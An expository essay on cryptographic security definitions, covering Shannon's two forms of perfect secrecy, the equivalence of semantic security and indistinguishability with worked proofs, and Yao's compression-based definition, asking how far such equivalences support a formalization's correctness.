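# Equivalent definitions as evidence that a security formalization is correct

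## What a security definition says, and what it means for two to be equivalent

A security definition is a mathematical condition that stands in for an informal notion such as "secret" or "private". Cryptographers write these conditions to prove a system secure, rather than wait to see whether somebody breaks it. But the proof is only as useful as the definition, and no theorem can settle whether the definition matches the informal notion, because the informal notion isn't mathematical.

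Support for a definition therefore has to come from somewhere else, and one possible source is agreement between definitions. Sometimes two definitions written for different reasons look nothing alike, and then someone proves that exactly the same systems satisfy both. This happened with logicians' definitions of "computable" in the 1930s, with encryption in the 1980s, and later with differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics about a group without exposing the people in it. In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, several central notions still lack an agreed definition, so it would be useful to know how strongly such agreement supports a definition.

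### The parts of a definition

In *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, Rogaway (2004) says that definitions came to cryptography in 1982, when Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined what an encryption scheme should achieve, though he admits that this simplifies the history. Before then, he says, the only reason to trust a cipher was that clever people had tried and failed to break it.

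A definition in this style specifies the kind of object, what an adversary may do to it, and when the adversary has succeeded. An adversary is any algorithm or observer, within stated limits, that tries to defeat the system. Specifying the kind of object does not by itself require any security. Goldreich, in *Foundations of Cryptography*, defines an encryption scheme as three algorithms (one makes keys, one encrypts, one decrypts) such that decryption recovers the message, and then points out that a scheme that sends the message unchanged fits this definition.

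Rogaway's worked example is the pseudorandom generator, a function G that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that ought to look random. As an object, a generator is any function from n-bit strings to N-bit strings with N larger than n. A function that turns every 100-bit seed into 200 zeros therefore counts as a generator. It is a terrible one, and a game shows why. The adversary is an algorithm D with a button, and each press of the button delivers an N-bit string. In one version of the game every string is G(s) for a fresh random seed s. In the other version every string consists of N truly random bits. D does not know which version is running, and it outputs 1 if it judges that the strings came from G. Its *advantage* is

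Pr[D outputs 1 when the strings come from G] − Pr[D outputs 1 when the strings are random].

An adversary that ignores the strings and flips a coin has advantage 0, so the advantage measures how much better D does than guessing. Against the all-zeros generator, D presses the button once and outputs 1 if it gets 200 zeros. Its advantage is 1 − 2⁻²⁰⁰, which is practically 1. Boneh and Shoup (2017), in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, describe this pattern in general terms, with two experiments that have the same rules for the adversary and differ only in what it faces.

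For any generator, some adversary has an advantage of at least one half in this game. It tries all 2ⁿ seeds and outputs 1 if one of them yields the string it was given. But this takes 2ⁿ steps, which is infeasible once n reaches a few hundred. A usable definition therefore has to exclude unreasonably slow adversaries and allow tiny advantages. The traditional approach lets a security parameter n (here the length of the seed) grow, admits only adversaries whose running time is at most polynomial in n, and requires their advantage to be *negligible*, meaning smaller than 1/nᶜ for every constant c once n is large enough. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but 1/n¹⁰ is not. Rogaway and Mihir Bellare popularized an alternative that defines only the advantage and leaves users to judge how much is acceptable.

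The same generator can illustrate a *reduction*. Suppose G is good, and let H(s) be G(s) with every bit flipped. To prove that H is also good, we turn any adversary D against H into an adversary against G. The new adversary flips every bit of each string it receives, runs D on the result, and copies D's output. If the strings came from G, D receives outputs of H. If they were random, D still receives random bits, because flipping random bits leaves them random. The new adversary therefore has exactly the same advantage against G as D has against H, and takes barely more time. Since no efficient adversary does well against G, none does well against H. Goldwasser and Micali's proof that their encryption protocol met their definition had the same structure, with a much harder step in the middle.

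### Perfect secrecy in two forms

Rogaway's date of 1982 leaves out one definition more than thirty years older. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, Shannon (1949) asked what would make an intercepted ciphertext useless to an enemy with unlimited time and manpower. The enemy knows how the cipher works and how likely each message was beforehand, but not the key, which the sender and receiver drew at random, independently of the message.

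Write M for the message, C for the ciphertext, and Enc(m) for the encryption of a particular message m under a random key. Shannon's definition, which can go by the name of the *message form*, is that seeing the ciphertext leaves the probability of every message where it was. For every probability distribution over messages, every message m and every ciphertext c that can occur,

Pr[M = m | C = c] = Pr[M = m].

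Shannon's reason for it was that an enemy whose probabilities haven't moved has no cause to act differently from before.

The *ciphertext form* is that any two messages produce the same distribution of ciphertexts. For every two messages m₀ and m₁ and every ciphertext c,

Pr[Enc(m₀) = c] = Pr[Enc(m₁) = c].

There are no beliefs in this condition and no distribution over messages. The only randomness is in the encryption. (Textbooks are careless with the names. Reyzin, in *Information-Theoretic Encryption*, calls the message form "perfect secrecy" and the ciphertext form "Shannon secrecy", and warns that other people swap the two.)

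Shannon proved that the same ciphers satisfy both. The proof needs only Bayes' rule, which here reads

Pr[M = m | C = c] = Pr[Enc(m) = c] × Pr[M = m] / Pr[C = c].

If the ciphertext form holds, then Pr[Enc(m) = c] has the same value q for every message m. The overall probability of seeing c is an average of these values, weighted by how likely each message is, so it is also q. In Bayes' rule, the q in the numerator cancels the q in the denominator, leaving the message form.

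In the other direction, take any m₀, m₁ and c. The message form holds for every distribution over messages, so it holds for the one that gives m₀ and m₁ a probability of one half each. If c never occurs under that distribution, neither message encrypts to c, so Pr[Enc(m₀) = c] and Pr[Enc(m₁) = c] are both zero. If c does occur, the message form implies that the probability of m₀ given c is still one half, so by Bayes' rule Pr[Enc(m₀) = c] equals Pr[C = c]. The same holds for m₁, so the two probabilities are equal.

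The second half of the proof depends on the words "for every distribution". Suppose the message form had to hold for only one distribution, and that distribution made a single message certain. Every cipher would satisfy it, including the one that sends the message unchanged, because an enemy who is already certain of the message has nothing to learn.

The smallest cipher that meets the definition is the one-bit one-time pad. The key k is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and the ciphertext is m ⊕ k, which is m if the key is 0 and the opposite bit if the key is 1. The ciphertext form has only four probabilities to check, and each is 1/2, since a 0 encrypts to 0 or 1 with equal chance, and so does a 1. For the message form, suppose the enemy initially thinks the message is 1 with probability 0.9, and then sees the ciphertext 0. Either the message and key were both 1, which has probability 0.9 × 0.5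 = 0.45, or both were 0, which has probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The probability that the message is 1 is therefore still 0.45/0.50 = 0.9.

If the key is biased so that it is 0 with probability 3/4, both forms fail, as they should if they are equivalent. The ciphertext form fails because a 0 now encrypts to 0 with probability 3/4, and a 1 encrypts to 0 with probability 1/4. The other form fails because seeing a 0 changes the enemy's estimate of the message. The weights are 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 for a 1 and 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 for a 0, so the probability that the message is 1 drops from 0.9 to 0.75.

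### Implication, equivalence and separation

Two security definitions are equivalent if each implies the other. In *Relations among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1998) say that one definition *implies* another if every scheme that meets the first also meets the second. A *separation* is a scheme that meets the first but violates the second. They build their separations from a scheme that meets the first definition. They have to assume that such a scheme exists, because nobody has yet proved, without assumptions, that secure public-key encryption is possible.

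Perfect secrecy can be shown, without any assumptions, to be strictly stronger than a definition a beginner might write. The beginner might call a cipher secure if an enemy who sees the encryption of a random n-bit message has only a negligible chance of recovering the whole message. Perfect secrecy implies this, because the enemy can do no better than guess, with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of being right, but the converse is false. Suppose a cipher sends the first bit in the clear and hides the other n − 1 bits with a one-time pad. It meets the beginner's definition, because the enemy recovers the whole message with probability 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾, which is still negligible, yet the enemy reads the first bit every time. Goldreich rejects the beginner's definition because a scheme can leak part of the message without revealing all of it, and that part will matter in some application.

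When security definitions involve negligible advantages, two definitions are equivalent if they agree about which schemes are secure as the key length n grows. An attacker's advantage against a particular scheme at a fixed key length can still differ greatly between the two. For example, a reduction may turn an advantage of a against one definition into an advantage of only a/n⁵ against the other. If a/n⁵ is always negligible, then so is a, so the reduction proves that schemes meeting the second definition also meet the first. But at a fixed key length, a factor of n⁵ can be the difference between a safe system and a broken one.

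### Rewordings

Some equivalences are too trivial to be evidence that a definition is correct. *Deterministic Encryption* (Bellare, Fischlin and colleagues, 2008) gives two formulas for the same advantage. A hidden fair coin decides which of two experiments the adversary faces, and the adversary guesses the coin. One formula for its advantage is 2 × Pr[the guess is right] − 1. The other is the probability that it guesses 1 when the coin is 1, minus the probability that it guesses 1 when the coin is 0. Because the coin is fair, the probability of a right guess is the average of the first of these probabilities and one minus the second. Doubling that average and subtracting 1 gives the second formula. The two formulas would agree even if the experiments were badly chosen, so their agreement is no reason to trust the definition.

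Perfect secrecy is a less clear case. The proof is a few lines of algebra, and Shannon presented the ciphertext form as a necessary and sufficient condition for the definition he had already adopted, not as a rival to it. But someone who had never heard of Bayes' rule could arrive at the ciphertext form directly, by requiring that the distribution of ciphertexts be the same for every message. The length of the proof therefore seems a poor guide. A better test is whether a competent person could have accepted one definition and doubted the other before seeing the proof. The two formulas for advantage clearly fail this test, while the two forms of perfect secrecy pass it, though the doubt would be brief. For the computational versions of the same two ideas, where the adversary has limited time, Reyzin reports in *Encryption* that the equivalence surprises many people.

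### Two uses of an equivalence

*The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Cryptosystems* (Micali, Rackoff and Sloan, 1987) proves that three definitions of security for public-key encryption are equivalent in the computational setting. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt with a published key but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt. Two of the definitions came from Goldwasser and Micali and one from Andrew Yao, and the paper calls them "very different". Its abstract says that their equivalence "provides evidence that the right formalization of the notion of security has been reached".

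Other cryptographers have made the same inference more cautiously. Reyzin tells students that the equivalence of the two forms of perfect secrecy gives "some level of assurance" that the formalizations are correct. Bellare, Fischlin and their co-authors write of increasing confidence in having the "right" notion, and the quotation marks are theirs. Micali and his co-authors write of *the* right formalization, without quotation marks, as though one exists. Whether agreement between definitions is strong enough evidence for that is open to dispute. Rogaway, for one, judges a definition mainly by how many people and papers go on to use it.

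Equivalences also have a second, undisputed use. Once two definitions are known to agree, a cryptographer can prove things with the convenient one and interpret the result with the intuitive one. For example, Shannon proved that a cipher with perfect secrecy needs at least as many keys as there are messages. Take a ciphertext c that can arise from some message. By the ciphertext form, it can then arise from every message, so for each message there is a key that turns it into c. No key can do this for two messages, because the receiver couldn't tell which one to recover, so there are at least as many keys as messages. This proof doesn't mention beliefs, but the message form lets us interpret the result in terms of what an eavesdropper believes. To keep the eavesdropper from learning anything about an n-bit message, the two parties need about n bits of key.

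That requirement is why most of cryptography settles for security against adversaries with limited time, where again one definition is closer to intuition and another is easier to use in proofs. Goldreich calls semantic security, under which a ciphertext does not help an efficient adversary compute any function of the message, the most natural definition. Indistinguishability, under which no efficient adversary can tell which of two known messages a ciphertext hides, is more technical, but he recommends it for showing that a particular scheme is secure. Bellare, Fischlin and their co-authors had the same motive for comparing seven definitions of privacy for encryption that uses no randomness, since the simpler definitions were easier to apply and the more elaborate ones were closer to intuition. They proved that the simpler definitions were no weaker, which had been an open question.

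Which definition is more convenient depends on the task. Reyzin notes that semantic security can be a much more powerful tool when encryption is one component of a larger protocol, because it applies to every function of the message that an adversary might want to compute. This second use of the equivalence requires only the theorem. If both definitions had missed the same kind of attack, a cryptographer could still switch freely between them, and every proof would still be valid.

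## The proof that semantic security equals ciphertext indistinguishability

Public-key encryption cannot have perfect secrecy. Reyzin points out that the ciphertext and the public key together determine the message, so an eavesdropper with unlimited time could find it by trying every possibility. A public-key scheme can at most ensure that no *efficient* adversary learns anything useful from the ciphertext. Goldwasser and Micali wrote two definitions of this, and the proof that the definitions are equivalent is short enough to give in full.

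### What Goldwasser and Micali wanted

*Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1982) was motivated partly by the goal of letting two people play poker over the telephone by exchanging encrypted cards. Stopping a player from working out the other's whole card isn't enough, because leaking just the suit or colour would spoil the game. Shamir, Rivest and Adleman had proposed a protocol for the same game, but they couldn't prove that it hid partial information, and Richard Lipton showed that it leaked one bit.

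Public-key schemes of the time used trapdoor functions, which anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret can invert. Goldwasser and Micali compared encrypting this way to covering a face with a handkerchief. An observer can still recognize close relatives and see a stranger's height and hair colour. Similarly, a function that is hard to invert in general may be easy to invert on English sentences, and even when inversion is hard, the output may reveal something about the input.

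One of their examples uses powers modulo a large prime p. Let g be a number whose powers leave every remainder from 1 to p − 1 on division by p, and let y be the remainder of gˣ. For suitable primes, nobody knows an efficient way to recover x from y. But x is even exactly when y is a square modulo p, which can be tested quickly by raising y to the power (p − 1)/2 and checking whether the remainder is 1. So y reveals the last bit of x, even though it hides x as a whole. For example, when p = 7 and g = 3, the test is to cube y. The even powers of 3 leave remainders 2, 4 and 1, whose cubes all leave 1, and the odd powers leave 3, 6 and 5, whose cubes all leave 6.

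Goldwasser and Micali's 1982 definition covered only yes-or-no properties that are easy to compute, and they proved their scheme secure only for messages that are all equally likely. In *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984), they dropped both limits. They now called their definition semantic security, applied it to any function of the message and any distribution over messages, and presented it as Shannon's perfect secrecy for an adversary with limited computing power. The paper also defines "polynomial security", which most people now call indistinguishability. To show that their scheme was semantically secure, they proved that it met this second definition and that every scheme that meets it is semantically secure.

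### The two definitions

For indistinguishability, take any two messages m₀ and m₁ of the same length. Someone generates a fresh pair of keys, flips a fair coin i, and encrypts mᵢ. The adversary T receives the public key, both messages and the ciphertext, and has to guess i. A scheme has *indistinguishable encryptions* if for every efficient T and every such pair of messages,

Pr[T guesses i correctly] ≤ 1/2 + a negligible amount.

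The lengths have to match because every encryption scheme leaks something about the length of the message, as Goldreich (1993) proves in *A Uniform-Complexity Treatment of Encryption and Zero-Knowledge*. In *Private-Key Encryption*, Vadhan and Rosen (2006) start from the ciphertext form of secrecy and reach the same condition by allowing only tests that a feasible algorithm can carry out.

Semantic security needs a baseline, because an eavesdropper can often guess well without any ciphertext. Let m come from some distribution, and let f be any function of the message. The best blind guess at f(m) is its most likely value, which is right with probability

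p = the largest value of Pr[f(m) = v], over all v.

If m is a card from a shuffled deck and f is its suit, p is 1/4. If f is whether the card is an ace, p is 12/13, because "no" is right for 48 of the 52 cards. An eavesdropper who is right about aces 92% of the time may therefore have learned nothing at all. A scheme is *semantically secure* if for every distribution, every f and every efficient adversary A,

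Pr[A(public key, Enc(m)) = f(m)] ≤ p + a negligible amount.

Goldwasser and Micali let the adversary choose f after seeing the public key, so p is an average over keys. They also allowed functions that no algorithm can compute. For example, if the messages are programs, f(m) could be whether m ever halts.

In both definitions, the adversary only eavesdrops. It is a family of circuits, one for each key length n, whose size grows at most polynomially in n. Each circuit can have polynomially many bits of fixed information built into it, and both directions of the proof use this.

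### Why deterministic public-key encryption fails

An encryption algorithm that uses no randomness always turns the same message into the same ciphertext. With a public key, such an algorithm fails both definitions, because the adversary can encrypt a guess and compare the result with the ciphertext.

The original RSA scheme is deterministic. It encrypts m by raising it to a published power and taking the remainder modulo a published number N. If the power is 3 and N is 33, the message 2 encrypts to 8 and the message 3 encrypts to 27. An adversary who knows that the message is 2 or 3 and sees the ciphertext 27 can encrypt both messages and learn that the message is 3. This method is right every time, so the encryptions are distinguishable. A larger N does not prevent the attack, because the adversary only encrypts candidate messages and never needs to invert the encryption.

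The same attack breaks semantic security. If the two messages are equally likely and f is which of them was sent, a guess made without the ciphertext is right half the time, while the adversary is always right. If the message is a playing card, the adversary can build a complete table of ciphertexts with 52 encryptions.

Even when there are too many possible messages to list in a table, a deterministic scheme isn't semantically secure, because the ciphertext is itself a function of the message. For example, Goldwasser and Micali let f(m) be whether Enc(m) is even, which anyone can tell from the ciphertext. Semantic security covers every function of the message, including useless ones like this. The attack on a short list of messages is a serious problem even without this example.

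Their remedy was to give each message many ciphertexts, from which the sender picks one at random. The receiver publishes N, the product of two secret primes, and a number y that is not a square modulo either prime. To encrypt a 0, the sender picks a random x that shares no factor with N and sends x² modulo N. To encrypt a 1, the sender sends y × x² modulo N. Take 7 and 11 as the primes, so that N is 77, and let y be 6. Choosing x as 2, 3 or 5 turns a 0 into 4, 9 or 25 and a 1 into 24, 54 or 73, and each bit has 15 possible ciphertexts. To decrypt, the receiver, who knows the primes, checks whether the ciphertext is a square modulo 7. For large N, nobody knows an efficient way to tell encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1 without the primes, and the scheme's security depends on the assumption that none exists. An eavesdropper who guesses the message correctly and encrypts it will almost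 certainly get a different ciphertext from the one sent.

In private-key encryption, the eavesdropper can't encrypt guesses, so it can't mount this attack directly. The attack becomes possible again once the adversary can get messages of its choice encrypted. Beame (2006), in *Semantic Security vs Indistinguishability Security*, notes that the encryption algorithm in that setting must either use randomness or keep a changing internal state.

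### From semantic security to indistinguishability

The proof of this direction is short. As in the previous section's reductions, we assume that a scheme fails the definition we want to establish and show that it also fails the one we started from.

Suppose T can tell encryptions of m₀ from encryptions of m₁, and guesses correctly with probability 1/2 + a. Let m be m₀ or m₁ with probability 1/2 each, and let f(m₀) = 0 and f(m₁) = 1. Without the ciphertext, any guess at f(m) is right with probability 1/2. With the ciphertext, T's guess at which message was encrypted is also a guess at f(m), and it is right with probability 1/2 + a. If a is not negligible, the scheme isn't semantically secure.

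T receives m₀ and m₁ as inputs, but the adversary in the definition of semantic security receives only the public key and the ciphertext. If the adversary is a family of circuits, the circuit for each n can have its two messages built in. This doesn't work if the adversary has to be a single ordinary program that works for every n, since such a program can't contain a different pair of messages for each n. Goldreich found that the earlier proof by Micali, Rackoff and Sloan seemed to depend on circuits for this reason.

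He repaired it by giving the adversary side information. His plaintext is a label, either all zeros or all ones, followed by the two messages in an order that depends on the label. The adversary knows the two messages but not their order, and tries to find the label. Because the scheme encrypts block by block, the adversary can cut out the ciphertext of the last block and run T on it. Knowing which message is in the last block reveals the label.

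### From indistinguishability to semantic security

The converse is harder because we have to start from an adversary that may be attacking any function, but the idea is still simple. *Indistinguishability and semantic security* gives the example that anyone who can reliably tell whether an object is green can tell a green object from a yellow one.

Dodis and Ruhl (1999), in *GM-Security and Semantic Security Revisited*, turned this into a proof of about a page. Suppose a predictor A breaks semantic security, so that for some message distribution and some function f, A computes f(m) from the ciphertext of m more often than the best guess made without the ciphertext. They use A to build a distinguisher T. Given m₀, m₁ and a ciphertext, T runs A on the ciphertext and compares the output with f(m₀) and f(m₁). If the output equals exactly one of them, T outputs the corresponding message. Otherwise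 T picks one of the two messages at random.

To see how well T does, draw both messages independently from the distribution and encrypt one of them. There are four cases.

| A's output equals f of the encrypted message | A's output equals f of the other message | What T does | T's chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | names the encrypted message | 1 |
| no | yes | names the other message | 0 |
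| yes | yes | flips a coin | 1/2 |
| no | no | flips a coin | 1/2 |

T's chance of being right is 1/2 higher than a coin flip's in the first row and 1/2 lower in the second. Its overall chance of being right is therefore 1/2 plus half the difference between the probabilities of these two rows.

Now let r be the *prediction rate*, the probability that A's output equals f of the encrypted message, and let g be the *guessing rate*, the probability that it equals f of the other message. The prediction rate is the probability of the first row plus that of the third. The guessing rate is the probability of the second row plus that of the third. When we subtract, the third row cancels, and what is left is the difference we need:

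Pr[T is right] = 1/2 + (r − g)/2.

A receives neither the other message nor anything computed from it, so its output is a blind guess at f of that message. The guessing rate g therefore can't exceed p, the success rate of the best blind guess. If A beats p by some amount a, then r − g is at least a, and T is right with probability at least 1/2 + a/2.

For example, let f(m) be a bit that is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let A predict it correctly 60% of the time. The guessing rate is 50%, so T is right with probability 1/2 + (0.60 − 0.50)/2, which is 55%. We can check this by counting cases. Half the time, the two messages have the same bit, so T flips a coin and is right 50% of the time. The other half of the time, exactly one message matches A's output, and T is right whenever A is, which is 60% of the time. The average of the two cases is 55%.

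Under the formula, easy guesses also don't improve T's accuracy. A predictor that always answers "not an ace" has a prediction rate and a guessing rate of 12/13, so T is right half the time. If A names the suit correctly 40% of the time, compared with a guessing rate of 25%, T is right 57.5% of the time.

These success rates are averages over pairs of messages drawn at random. If the average is at least 1/2 + a/2, the success rate for some pair must be at least that high, and indistinguishability rules out even one such pair. The 1984 definition required only that no efficient algorithm could *find* a distinguishable pair. The proof still works under that definition if the distribution is easy to sample, because an adversary can draw pairs at random.

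### The restriction to checkable functions

T has to compare A's output with f(m₀) and f(m₁) efficiently. Dodis and Ruhl therefore restrict semantic security to functions that are *polynomially verifiable*, meaning that f(m) is not too long and that an efficient test, given m and a proposed value, can tell whether the value is f(m). The function may be hard to compute. For example, if m is a large number and f(m) is the list of its prime factors, nobody knows an efficient way to find the list in general, but it is easy to check a proposed list by testing that each factor is prime and multiplying the factors together. The function that tells whether a program halts is excluded, because no algorithm can check every answer.

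I don't think their defense of the restriction works. They call it more natural than the original because a guess is of no use to an adversary who can't verify it, but their test needs the message as an input, and the eavesdropper doesn't have the message. The eavesdropper may be unable to confirm a guess at even the first bit of m, which is as easy to check as a function can be when m is known. Goldwasser and Micali took the opposite view in 1982, when they warned that it is dangerous if an adversary can understand a message even without being able to prove what it is. An enemy who learns the likely date of an attack will act on it without proof. The restriction is better seen as a requirement of this particular proof, and the proof in the next part shows that the restriction does no harm.

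The new proof is shorter and links the two kinds of adversary more tightly. If A beats blind guessing by n⁻ᶜ, T beats a coin flip by n⁻ᶜ/2. Dodis and Ruhl give n⁻²ᶜ, the square of n⁻ᶜ, as the corresponding figure for the original reduction. In the 1984 proof, a predictor with advantage ε yields two messages for which the distinguisher's rates of outputting 1 differ by ε/20. But the proof guarantees only that about a fraction ε/10 of the messages will work, so it has to search for one. An adversary that picked a message at random would have an advantage of order ε², which is presumably where the square comes from.

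Suppose no feasible adversary can distinguish two ciphertexts with an advantage above 2⁻⁴⁰. The Dodis and Ruhl reduction then implies that no feasible adversary beats blind guessing of a checkable function by more than about 2⁻³⁹. A reduction that squares the advantage gives a bound of only 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

Dodis and Ruhl concluded that the two notions were much more similar than people had believed. Both that similarity and the history of the definitions affect how strongly the equivalence counts as evidence. Goldwasser and Micali wrote both definitions, and their own proof was useful only if indistinguishability implied semantic security, so it is not much of a coincidence that it does. The converse, that semantic security implies indistinguishability, is harder to explain as design, because they didn't need it and their 1984 paper doesn't prove it.

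### The proof with a dummy message

The proof that textbooks now use replaces the ciphertext instead of the message. It goes with a slightly different form of semantic security, which Goldreich and Reyzin both give. In place of the best blind guess, the definition has a second efficient algorithm B, which tries to compute f(m) without seeing the ciphertext. Both algorithms know the length of the message, and both receive the same side information h(m), which stands for whatever the eavesdropper has learned from other sources. The requirement is that for every efficient A there is an efficient B such that, for every distribution and all functions f and h,

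Pr[A(public key, Enc(m), h(m), length of m) = f(m)] ≤ Pr[B(h(m), length of m) = f(m)] + a negligible amount.

This makes it a *simulation-based* definition: whatever the adversary produces, someone could have produced almost as well without the secret-bearing data.

To prove that indistinguishability implies semantic security, we let B generate its own key pair, encrypt a dummy message (a string of ones as long as m), run A on the dummy ciphertext together with h(m), and copy A's output. If encryptions are indistinguishable, A should behave almost the same on the dummy ciphertext as on an encryption of m.

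Suppose A succeeds more often than B by some non-negligible amount a. Since a is an average over messages, the gap is at least a for some message m*. We can then build a distinguisher for m* and the dummy. It runs A on the ciphertext it receives, with h(m*) as side information. If A outputs f(m*), the distinguisher guesses that the ciphertext hides m*, and otherwise it guesses the dummy. It guesses m* more often when the ciphertext hides m* than when it hides the dummy, and the difference is at least a. The encryptions are therefore distinguishable, contrary to assumption.

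In the earlier example with the fair bit, A is right 60% of the time on real ciphertexts and 50% of the time on dummies. For some message the gap is at least ten percentage points, so the distinguisher is right at least 55% of the time. The loss is therefore the same as in the Dodis and Ruhl proof.

But the distinguisher never has to compute or check f, because it needs only the value f(m*) for one fixed message m*, and that string can be built into the circuit. Suppose f(m*) is whether the program m* halts. There are two candidate circuits, one with "yes" built in and one with "no", and one of them is the distinguisher. We may have no way of knowing which, but indistinguishability rules out every small distinguishing circuit, including those that nobody knows how to choose.

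This is also why restricting semantic security to checkable functions does not weaken the definition. The proof that semantic security implies indistinguishability used only one function, which was 0 on one message and 1 on another and is trivial to check. So a scheme that protects all checkable functions has indistinguishable encryptions, and by the dummy-message proof it also protects the uncheckable ones. Goldreich reaches the same conclusion for a restriction to functions computable in polynomial time.

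Building in f(m*) requires the adversary to be a circuit and f not to depend on the public key, since otherwise there would be a different value for every key. For ordinary programs, Goldreich has the distinguisher search for a useful value itself, without referring to f. Given m and the dummy, it encrypts each of them many times, runs A on all the ciphertexts, and counts how often each output occurs. If some value v turns up noticeably more often for one message than for the other, the distinguisher runs A on the real challenge and checks whether the output is v. Goldwasser and Micali had already used much the same search in 1984, with a fixed message drawn from the distribution instead of Goldreich's string of ones. The search makes the reduction looser, since an adversary that beats B by n⁻ᶜ gives a distinguisher with an advantage of only 1/(32n²ᶜ), which is again quadratic.

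Beame's substitute is instead an encryption of a second message drawn independently from the same distribution. His baseline is how often the adversary's output then matches f of the first message. This is the same as the guessing rate in the Dodis and Ruhl proof, with the names of the two messages swapped. He checks the output by computing f, so his version covers only functions that are easy to compute.

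### Why proofs use one definition and users care about the other

A direct proof that a new scheme is semantically secure must handle an adversary trying to learn an unknown function of a message from an unknown distribution. A proof of indistinguishability involves two known messages and one hidden bit, which is much closer to the problems cryptographers assume to be hard.

Goldwasser and Micali's proof for their own scheme shows how much this helps. Suppose T distinguishes the three-bit messages 000 and 111, and outputs 1 on 50% of the encryptions of 000 and on 62% of the encryptions of 111. We can change 000 into 111 one bit at a time and measure how often T outputs 1 on encryptions of each message along the way. The rates might be 50% for 000, 52% for 100, 60% for 110 and 62% for 111. The rate changes by twelve percentage points over three steps, so at least one step must change it by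 four or more. Here the step from 100 to 110 changes it by eight.

The scheme encrypts each bit separately, as a square for 0 and a non-square for 1, so this step can be used to recognize squares. To test whether a number z is a square, one puts it between a fresh encryption of 1 and a fresh encryption of 0, and gives the result to T. If z is a square, this is an encryption of 100, and T outputs 1 with probability 52%. If not, it is an encryption of 110, and the probability is 60%. Multiplying z by a random square doesn't change whether it is a square, so one can repeat the test with fresh numbers until it is clear which probability applies. An efficient T would therefore give an efficient way to recognize squares modulo N, which the scheme assumes is impossible.

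This argument starts from two messages, but an adversary who predicts some arbitrary function f of the message does not obviously suggest which two to use. For example, f might be whether the message contains an odd number of ones, or whether it is a grammatical sentence. The equivalence proof supplies the two messages that the argument needs.

The poker players, though, want to be sure that an opponent can't find out a card's suit, whether it is an ace, or whether it completes a straight, given everything that has happened in the game so far. They have little reason to care whether the opponent can distinguish encryptions of two cards that the opponent already knows. Each fact they want hidden is a choice of f, and the history of the game goes into h. Semantic security covers all of these facts, and the cryptographer who proved the scheme secure didn't have to consider any of them individually.

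## How the encryption definitions were made to agree, and where they separate

Goldwasser and Micali wrote both definitions in the previous section, so the two may agree partly because of their common origin. Andrew Yao's definition, also from 1982, started instead from the theory of data compression.

### Yao's definition

Suppose a sender wants to convey a long series of messages to a receiver who has their ciphertexts but not the secret key. If the ciphertexts reveal anything useful, the sender can leave that part out and transmit fewer bits. Under Yao's definition, a scheme is secure if having the ciphertexts doesn't reduce the number of bits the sender must transmit. Both parties have to work in feasible time, since a receiver with unlimited time could break any public-key scheme and the sender would have nothing to transmit.

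The one-time pad with a biased key, which fails both forms of perfect secrecy, also fails a test of this kind. Its key bit is 0 with probability 3/4, so the ciphertext bit equals the message bit three times out of four. Suppose the messages are 1,000 fair coin flips. A receiver without the ciphertexts needs 1,000 bits from the sender, because nobody can compress fair coin flips. A receiver with the ciphertexts only needs to know where they differ from the messages, which is at about a quarter of the positions. Shannon's formula for compressing biased coin flips gives about 0.811 bits per position, so about 811 bits are enough.

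The same method connects Yao's definition to indistinguishability. Suppose the sender's messages are a random sequence of m₀s and m₁s, and an efficient adversary T can guess from a ciphertext which of the two was encrypted with 60% accuracy. The sender and receiver both run T on every ciphertext, using the same random choices, and the sender transmits only a compressed list of T's mistakes. For 1,000 messages, this takes about 971 bits instead of 1,000, so a scheme whose encryptions are distinguishable also fails Yao's definition.

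In the other direction, suppose the ciphertexts do save bits. Encryptions of unrelated messages can't save any, because the two parties could have prepared those themselves with the public key. So if these replace the real ciphertexts, either the transmissions get longer or the receiver makes mistakes. Anyone who knows the messages can check for both efficiently, and that check distinguishes the real ciphertexts from the unrelated ones.

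### A scheme tailored to its messages

Micali and colleagues found that the three definitions, as Goldwasser, Micali and Yao had originally written them, were not equivalent. This was because the original definitions allowed a scheme to be given the message distribution in advance and adapt to it. The previous section's proofs instead fix the scheme first and then allow any message distribution.

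Their counterexample is a scheme that, when given a uniform distribution over n-bit messages, sends the all-zero message in the clear and encrypts every other message properly. An eavesdropper benefits only when the message is all zeros, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the scheme is semantically secure for this distribution. It also meets Yao's definition, because the exposed message saves the sender about n bits with probability 2⁻ⁿ, making the average saving negligible. But the definition of indistinguishability lets the adversary choose the two messages, and an adversary that chooses the all-zero message as one of them can always tell which was encrypted.

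The earlier proof that semantic security implies indistinguishability would draw the message from only the two being compared, each with probability one half. This proof no longer works, because a scheme given the new distribution as input would hide the all-zero message.

Micali and colleagues therefore required a single scheme to be secure for every distribution. This requirement makes the three definitions equivalent, which Micali and colleagues gave as one reason for adopting it. Sloan (1986), in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems*, had called the definitions "essentially equivalent", but the abstract of the joint paper omits "essentially".

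They also had a practical reason for the requirement. People want an encryption scheme that is safe for whatever they need to send, and its designer usually can't know the distribution of messages in advance. Someone who had never heard of the equivalence would also want to rule out the counterexample, since an all-zero message might be an empty account or a "no" to every question on a form. The change looks more like a repair than an attempt to fit the definitions to a desired theorem. But if the equivalence was also a reason for choosing the definitions, it can't fully support the claim that they are right.

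### Ordinary programs and prior knowledge

Goldreich, who extended the equivalence from circuits to ordinary programs, thought that programs were the better model of a real attacker. He thought it was enough to consider messages that some efficient procedure generates, because only such messages occur in practice. A scheme can then count as secure even if the encryptions of some pair of messages can be told apart, as long as no efficient program can find that pair. He acknowledged that the choice of model was controversial. His kind of reduction also works for circuits, but a reduction that relies on facts built into the circuit may not work for programs.

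This equivalence also required a change to the definitions. Goldreich gave the eavesdropper side information. This makes no difference for circuits, because a circuit can have the most helpful side information built in. For ordinary programs, it seems to make semantic security stronger than Goldwasser and Micali's version.

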